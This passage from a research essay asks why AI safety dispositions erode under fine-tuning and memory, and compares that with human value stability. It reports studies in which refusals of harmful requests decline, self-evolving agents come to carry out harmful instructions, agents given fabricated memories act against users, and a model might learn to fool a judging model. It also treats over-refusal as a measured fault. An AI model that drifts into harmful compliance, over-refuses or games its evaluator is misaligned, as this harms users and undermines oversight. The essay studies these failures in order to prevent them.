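Here π is the model in training, *Q* is any model that later fine-tuning might produce from it, and ρ limits how far *Q*'s answers can diverge from π's. There is no need to try out every *Q*, because the most damaging one is the one that shifts probability towards the answers with the lowest rewards. The objective then becomes

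−τ · ln(average of e^(−*r*/τ)),

where *r* is an answer's reward and a smaller τ puts more emphasis on bad answers. (The full version also has a penalty that keeps π close to the model it started from.)

Suppose one model always gives answers worth 0.8, while another gives answers worth 1 four times out of five and 0 the rest of the time. Both average 0.8, so ordinary reinforcement learning treats them as equally good. With τ = 0.2, the steady model still scores 0.8, but the erratic one scores only 0.32. Later training could make the erratic model's occasional bad answers common.

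The clearest result concerns a skill. The researchers trained a model with each method to a score of about 73% on a mathematics test, then fine-tuned both models on code. The mathematics score fell to 42.3% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only to 64.5% for the one trained with the robust version. The two models did equally well at coding.

In the safety experiments, the robust Mistral and Qwen models still became less safe when fine-tuned on either general instructions or mathematics, but their refusals of harmful requests declined more slowly. A rival method, which tries to remove a model's ability to give harmful answers, preserved safety better after mathematics training but not after training on general instructions. Adding a little replay during fine-tuning made the robust models safer still, so a developer could combine replay with robust training.

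The protection also holds only for changes up to a certain size. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried 48 fine-tuning settings and found that changes beyond this limit usually ruined the model's general usefulness too. Ordinary customers want a model that works, so they have little reason to exceed the limit. But someone trying to remove the refusals may choose data that do so efficiently, and the experiments used only ordinary data.

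### What closing the gap would take

Distillation already comes close to keeping a disposition as it was over three tasks. Llama ended with nearly the same harmful compliance and over-refusal as it had at the start. But none of the methods tested on Mistral produced a model that reliably refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A sensible approach would be to get this balance right first, through training that includes plenty of harmless requests, and then use distillation to preserve it. Alssum and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but without a measure of over-refusal before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the balance was right.

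Any such approach would also have to work over far more than three or six tasks, because losses too small to notice can add up. If each task removed 2% of what remained of a disposition, about a third would be left after 50 tasks. Using the original model as the teacher for every task, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, should limit this build-up because the teacher never changes. But it would also hinder later changes that the developer wants, such as correcting a bad habit.

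Dispositions other than refusal are harder to preserve because a developer has to know what to protect. A store of refused requests contains nothing about a farmer's horses, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve the concern for animals that Seawell and colleagues saw decline after training on helpfulness data. Distillation on a wide range of everyday prompts might protect dispositions that nobody had thought to list, but it would also preserve unnoticed faults. To test this approach, researchers would need to measure many kinds of behaviour before and after training, including some they had left out when choosing the prompts.

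Finally, the comparisons of replay and distillation used models with at most nine billion weights. Larger models may keep their dispositions better. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models with 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, the larger ones lost less safety for the same amount of change in their answers. But that experiment didn't measure over-refusal, and a large model could keep refusing harmful requests while becoming more reluctant to help with harmless ones.

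## Do memory mechanisms explain why human values last longer?

The argument from memory mechanisms consists of four claims: human values survive new learning, the trained dispositions of language models do not, brains protect old learning in ways that models lack, and that protection explains the difference.

The best support for this explanation comes from narrow fine-tuning. None of the mathematics problems in Alssum and colleagues' experiment required a refusal, so training on them was focused learning, like the penguin training that damaged a network's knowledge of other birds. The remedy in CLS theory is to mix in old examples, and replaying a few safety examples in the experiment prevented almost all of the damage to safety.

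The theory doesn't fit this case perfectly, though. In its revised form, only new material that conflicts with the old needs interleaving, so the theory explains the damage only if mathematics problems conflict with refusals. They might, since every example shows a request being answered, but every film review in the other training set got an answer too, and those did much less damage.

The experiment also shows only that replay can preserve a disposition in a network. Human values could survive for some other reason.

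### Stable people, changeable models

People's values do change, especially in young adulthood, and their jobs may contribute. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that people in sales often get better at manipulating others. These examples are illustrations and aren't supported by data. People may also misremember their old priorities, which would make their values seem steadier than they were.

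The panel studies do not rely on recall, because participants recorded their priorities at the time. Most kept recognizable priorities for a decade or more. But a panel can miss a change in what a value means to someone, such as a person who rates kindness highly for twenty years while changing their mind about who deserves it. The claim that human values last is therefore fairly well supported for broad priorities, but less so for conduct.

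The claim about models faces a different objection. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen points out that developers train a language model in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models.

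This is good evidence about skills but weaker evidence about dispositions, because of the order of training. A model learns most of its skills first, so they have to survive the later stages of training. Safety training comes near the end, so a released model has had little further training that could damage its effects.

In an example Chan gives, someone trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a model that had only been through pretraining. With about 20 billion weights, it is larger than most of the models in the fine-tuning experiments. However, web text directly trains a model to continue web text, so the model may have learned an opposing habit as well as forgetting its old one. Dispositions don't survive some kinds of training in many small and medium-sized models, but this is unproven for the largest.

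### Do language models already have a fast system?

Models can have versions of some of the brain's memory mechanisms. Engineers can add replay or weight penalties to training, and a model in use can already learn a new fact or rule quickly from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book.

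*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compares the context window to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd instead compares the context window to working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now. He compares memory for events to retrieval, in which a system saves notes or past conversations outside the model, searches them when a new question arrives, and adds the best matches to the context window. Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights like those in LoRA.

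| System | Learns from one experience | How long it lasts | Transfer to the slow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Yes | Until the text leaves the window | None |
| Retrieval memory | Yes | Until someone deletes it | None |
| Adapter | Usually needs many examples | Until someone removes it | Only if developers merge it into the main weights |
| Hippocampus | Yes | Days to years, perhaps a lifetime for detailed memories | Gradual, through replay, according to CLS theory |

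Retrieval is the closest match to the hippocampus. A cue brings back a stored episode, and saving one episode doesn't damage another. Retrieval can also make knowledge more flexible. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, although it can easily answer when the sentence is in its context window. Putting the original training material back in the window helped the paper's models with many problems of this kind. But the researchers made sure that retrieval would find the right material, and an ordinary search can't guarantee that.

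Models mainly lack selective transfer from the fast system into the weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares this gap to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. H.M. had that condition and seems to have kept his moral standards, so the gap alone wouldn't make a model's dispositions unstable. If anything, it protects them, because nothing can overwrite them while the weights stay fixed. The damage comes from fine-tuning, which skips the fast system and writes new material directly into the weights.

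Several teams are trying to transfer what a model learns in conversation into its weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* describes a system that reviews the day's conversations overnight, writes training examples from them and fine-tunes the model on those examples. This kept 80.4% of the knowledge, compared with 36.8% after three rounds of the usual method, which summarizes old conversations to make room for new ones.

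Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, argue that current memory systems have "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". In their system, a second network reads a user's past conversations and produces an adapter in one pass, without fine-tuning. Retrieval supplies details such as dates and names. On one test of memory for long conversations, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 40.6% of questions correctly with retrieval alone, 22.0% with the adapter alone and 51.6% with both. The adapter helped a little even when the researchers gave the model the relevant passages. On a second test, adding the adapter to retrieval raised the score by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

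The main weights stay frozen in this system, so it avoids the neocortex's problem of fitting new knowledge in among the old. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* describes Hope, an experimental design that comes closer to having this problem. Some of its weights update often and others rarely, somewhat like the different-sized beakers in Benna and Fusi's model of a synapse. In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in the context window. Ordinary models lost much of their Manchu once Kalamang was added, while a version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it.

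These results concern knowledge, but dispositions depend on which experiences reach the weights. *EVAF* (2026) notes that in brains, novelty and reward help determine which memories get consolidated. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, call for similar policies on what an artificial system should store, replay and forget. Without such policies, a model that trained itself every night on a customer's mathematics problems would be doing narrow fine-tuning.

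Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they had generated themselves and found that all of them had become less safe. One computer-operating agent had refused harmful instructions before this training but carried them out afterwards.

### How memories can change goals while the weights stay fixed

Herd argues that an agent's effective goals can change even if its weights never do, because its values apply to the world through its beliefs. An agent with a lasting memory will store its conclusions to avoid working them out again, and some of those conclusions will affect what its values apply to. Suppose a model that has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes and records that some animals or AI systems count as people. It will then behave differently even though its training is intact.

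The two-weight network illustrates this. With both weights at 0.5, it outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). If an earlier part of the system starts changing that input to (1, 0), the output falls to 0.5, even though neither weight has changed.

Herd's human example is a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child hasn't forgotten anything, but now applies an old concern for animals to food, and no amount of consolidation would have prevented that. A values questionnaire might show no change in the child, while a test of behaviour, like those researchers give to models, would show a large one. This difference in measurement could explain some of the apparent gap between people and models.

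The best evidence that memory alone can weaken a disposition comes from Shao and colleagues. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context window, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

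This result fits Herd's conclusion better than Herd's explanation. The agent may not have formed a new belief about harm, since a page of coding advice could make every request look like a coding problem. A second experiment is closer to Herd's argument. The researchers gave an agent made-up records of past experiences, such as customers giving good ratings after refunds, and then a new case. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often did what had earned approval before, even when it hurt the user or the company.

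Other studies also find that text in the context window changes behaviour:

- Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. The researchers had picked safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so firmer refusals might have moved less.
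- Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or thrift. All eight models they tested let these facts affect actions where they were irrelevant.
- *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored facts about users also change how models reason about open-ended questions. Further training reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

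Memory makes such changes last, because an agent that keeps notes can build on its earlier conclusions for months. Coding agents already keep notes between sessions, which *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts as an early form of continual learning. When Herd wrote in 2025, agents did not yet direct their own memories in the way described in the argument. Herd has since become somewhat more optimistic about keeping such agents safe, but is still not very optimistic.

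### What else could keep a conscience in place

Suppose that brains do protect old learning better than models do. It still wouldn't follow that this protection is why values last.

Consolidation can preserve a prejudice or a bad habit as well as a sense of fairness. It could still explain why values last, since it only needs to protect values among other things. But the same mechanisms did not preserve the Korean adoptees' first language, although the children had a healthy hippocampus and neocortex. How much early learning survives seems to depend on something beyond consolidation, probably continued use. Indiscriminate preservation also matters to developers, since distillation preserved Mistral's faults along with everything else.

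Values may instead depend on reward systems that change little when people learn new facts. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people keep beliefs and desires separate in a way that language models don't. On this view, people update their beliefs by predicting what they will see and hear, which leaves their desires unchanged. Studying accountancy therefore wouldn't make someone dishonest, just as it wouldn't change their taste in food. A language model lacks this separation because the same weights hold both its facts and its habits of response.

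Storing values in reward systems, separately from facts, could keep them stable without replay, so this explanation competes with consolidation. It is incomplete, because reward systems also learn, even in people with amnesia. Separation would therefore protect values from new facts but not from new rewards. Another view is that human values are mostly concepts learned through language and culture, in which case separation would protect them less.

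Daily life may also keep reinforcing values, and people may resist persuasion by arguing back or avoiding those who want to change them.

Finally, the comparison doesn't control for the amount or kind of training. The police trainees had nine months of new experience, while the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. We can't compare these amounts by counting examples, because engineers choose the learning rate, which affects how much each example changes the model. The kind of training differs even more, because the trainees still went home in the evening, kept promises and argued with their families. To match the model's training, a person would have to do nothing but mathematics for months, with nobody to help, obey or deceive, and we don't know how that would affect their values.

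### Should a model learn more like a brain?

Chan proposes the web of beliefs as a design for models, and asks whether developers could adapt replay or elastic weight consolidation to keep a core of inner beliefs fixed while the model freely revises the outer ones. Networks may already do something similar, since some research suggests that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around older circuits and leaves them in place. People also defend their beliefs by explaining away conflicting evidence. Someone who catches a trusted friend lying, for example, may suppose that the friend had a good reason.

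An unchanging core may be hard to isolate, as Chan acknowledges, because abilities spread through a network and depend on one another. By Herd's argument, such a core also might not keep the model's conduct stable. A developer could permanently fix the rule "do not harm people", but the model's conduct could still change if its belief about who counts as a person changed, because that is an outer belief. Protecting that belief too would help, but each addition to the core leaves the model less able to learn. Chan also asks whether the inner beliefs would be the right ones, and how flexible people want a model's values to be.

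A different proposal is to build AI with a brain-like architecture and have it update by the brain's rules. One participant in an online debate about value drift argues that this would be safer because people are familiar with how other people change. We can roughly predict what a day of reading will do to an adult, but a comparable amount of fine-tuning could change a model more, or less, and in stranger ways. This is an argument for predictability, which is worth having even if the values change. But if human change is predictable because of drives, upbringing and social life, copying the brain's memory systems wouldn't be enough to make an AI predictable. The methods that engineers currently call brain-inspired, such as DeltaHippo, copy much less than that.

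More optimistic participants in the debates with Byrnes expect existing values to guide later learning. People interpret much of what happens to them based on what they already care about, which can strengthen those values. They also set goals that fit their values, and often notice when succeeding at a goal has led them away from what they wanted. A model might do the same if it checked new learning against its existing character. Regular character training, which teaches a model to behave according to a written description of the character its developers want, might help. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of this training every day.

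Byrnes doubts that this would work over very long periods of independent learning. Character training relies on patterns in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone on the internet who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then lied, training a model to follow that sentence would teach it to lie. The further a model's weights drift from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to trust such patterns. Developers could have a fixed judge score the model's behaviour, but strong training might teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training might not correct the drift.

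This objection applies mainly to a system that invents new fields by itself, which Byrnes thinks language models can't do. It matters less for a customer's few rounds of fine-tuning, where distillation from a fixed earlier model has worked fairly well. Guidance by existing values would also strengthen bad values in the same way as good ones, and it would stop helping once the guiding values had begun to change.

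### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Language models are the easiest place to start, because researchers can change one thing at a time. They could train four copies of a safety-trained model on mathematics until all four reached the same score, which would match the amount of new learning better than using the same number of examples. The first copy would train only on mathematics. The second would also train again on its old refusals. The third would get no old examples, but would be given new harmful requests and rewarded for handling them well. The fourth would get an equal amount of unrelated text, since mixing in any other data might reduce the effect of the mathematics.

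Replay and continued reinforcement would probably both help, so a useful test would set them against each other. Another copy of the model would replay its old refusals while its current users rewarded it for complying. The refusals should last if replay has the stronger effect and fade if reinforcement does. Alssum and colleagues came close to this test with their mixed data, where replay with distillation remained effective despite a good deal of contrary training.

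Researchers could test Byrnes's explanation by building two models that differ only in whether the part that evaluates outcomes shares its weights with the part that stores facts. If separating the two protects dispositions, the model with separate weights should keep its dispositions without replay.

Herd suggests giving agents a memory and letting them form beliefs in simple text-based worlds. Researchers could freeze the weights, let the agent's notes build up, measure how its behaviour changes and then delete the notes. If the old behaviour returned at once, the change was stored in the notes. Deleting half of them at a time would show whether the change came from one belief or from the amount of text.

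Researchers have less control over brains. They can't block a person's replay for months, but they can block ripples in mice. They could teach mice to hold back from a tempting reward, then teach them a new maze while blocking ripples in half of them. Both groups would get equal practice at holding back. If only the mice without ripples lost their restraint, that would mean replay protects an old habit from new learning. The experiment would test a causal step that the amnesia studies can't, although a mouse's restraint is not a value.

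In people, researchers could vary reinforcement instead. They could randomly assign volunteers to two courses of equal length and difficulty, only one of which gave them regular chances to help others. Before the course and a year later, they would measure how much the volunteers valued helping and how often they actually helped strangers. If consolidation is enough to maintain the value, both groups should keep it equally well. If the value needs practice, it should weaken more in the group with fewer chances to help. By a common rule of thumb, the study would need about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.
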